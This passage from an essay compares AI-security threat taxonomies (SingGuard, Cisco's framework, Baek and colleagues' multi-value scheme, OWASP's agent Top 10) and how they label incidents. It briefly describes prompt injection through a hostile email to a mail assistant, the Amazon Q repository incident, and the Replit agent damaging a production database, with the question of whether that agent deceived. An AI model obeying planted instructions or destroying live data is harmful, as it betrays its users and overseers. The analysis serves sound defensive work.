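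The counts are also partly circular, because the team built the taxonomy from a survey of the same three OWASP documents they used to validate it. A high score on a collection of incidents not used to design the taxonomy would be much stronger evidence.

Another imbalance matters more for agents. SingGuard has 160 variants for the user's request and 25 for the agent's response. It inspects the request first and relies on a later check of the response to catch attacks that arrive in tool results or documents. With the mail assistant, the user's request is usually innocent and the danger is in somebody else's email. In the benchmark that borrows from other researchers' tests, the team extracted such hidden instructions and presented them as standalone requests. This makes the models easier to compare, but it doesn't test whether they can find the instruction inside a normal-looking message.

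SingGuard had seven language models vote on whether each test sample was risky, with four votes needed for a label. This is a reasonable way to reduce individual errors, but a sample that split the models four to three gets the same label as a unanimous one, so the label doesn't show how hard the sample was to judge.

### Cisco's framework

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that existing lists each cover only part of the problem. Their framework, from the networking company Cisco, lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for achieving them, and 112 subtechniques. It also includes 25 categories of harmful content, which most security lists leave out, and covers an AI system's lifecycle from data collection to incident response.

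Separating what attackers want from how they pursue it should help with cases like Amazon Q, but Cisco applies the idea unevenly. It defines an objective as an attacker's ultimate goal, yet its first objective is goal hijacking. A thief who hijacks the mail assistant does so to get the contract, which is the ultimate goal. The framework also assigns each technique to a single objective, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques often serve several.

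Cisco rates the main frameworks, including its own, on seven dimensions that it chose itself. Its own framework gets "yes" on all seven. OWASP's gets "yes" only for AI security, "partial" for life cycle, agents and supply chain, and "no" for harmful content, multiple media (such as images and sound) and "unified integration". A framework designed to unify the others will naturally do well on that last dimension. The ratings can also go out of date. Invicti reports that the prompt injection entry in OWASP's 2026 list now covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video.

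The criticism of short lists is fair, but two people choosing among 112 subtechniques have more ways to disagree than two people choosing among ten risks. Even if they choose different subtechniques, they could still agree on the objective. This is a good reason to have levels, provided that people who publish counts state which level they used.

### Recording several answers at once

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, drop the search for a single correct label. Their scheme, which draws on 66 studies, describes a threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the kind of agent on which researchers have tested it. Each of these can have several values. Here is how three cases might look, with the last row giving the kind of agent involved:

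| | Hostile email to the mail assistant | Amazon Q | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part affected | The model's plan and the send tool | The agent's instructions and its file tools | The production database |
| Boundary crossed | From an outsider's email into the prompt | From the code repository into the product | From the agent into live systems |
| Property violated | Confidentiality | Integrity and availability, if it had worked | Integrity and availability |
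| Kind of agent | Single | Single | Single |

Someone classifying the Amazon Q incident no longer has to choose between supply chain and tool misuse, because the two go in different rows. Nor do they have to decide whether the agent in the Replit incident was deceptive. Data leakage, which has no entry in OWASP's agent lists, goes in the confidentiality row whether or not an attacker caused it.

Baek and colleagues state that the scheme does not represent time or cause, so a record might list the prompt, the memory and the send tool without showing which the attacker reached first. MITRE ATLAS keeps that sequence, which an investigator would want. Writing four answers also takes longer than writing one, and two people can still disagree about any of them, although they can see which answer they disagree on.

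Baek and colleagues also compare the threats that people have described with those that researchers have tested. In 22 studies that released their materials, most of the evidence concerned prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent. Threats between people and agents received less attention. They limit this finding to the studies they selected, but it is a useful warning that over-trust can be a numbered entry on OWASP's list, as prompt injection is, with much less testing.

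### The case for loose lists

OWASP could reasonably object that much of this criticism sets too high a standard. OWASP (2025) calls the Top 10 for agents "a clear starting point" for reducing risk, and in its longer guide it recommends that organisations choose a threat-modelling method that suits them. The entries were never mutually exclusive, as the overlap between T2 and T6 shows. SC Media reports that the 2026 list for LLM applications also stresses how far AI risks overlap.

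This is a good defence for a team designing a product. The mail assistant's designer needs to anticipate the hostile email, and it hardly matters whether T2 or T6 prompts them to do so. A short, widely read list may also do more good than a precise one that few people read. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 list in its first 48 hours. Overlap can even help, because a designer who skips one entry may find the same danger under another.

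The defence is weaker when people use the lists to count incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also want the Top 10 for agents to provide a "shared language", which requires people to use its terms in the same way. Incident records affect OWASP's 2026 ranking for LLM applications only through the labels somebody assigned to them, so a different person sorting the records could change the order without any change in the attacks. Such a ranking should come with its sorting rules and a measure of how often independent sorters agreed.
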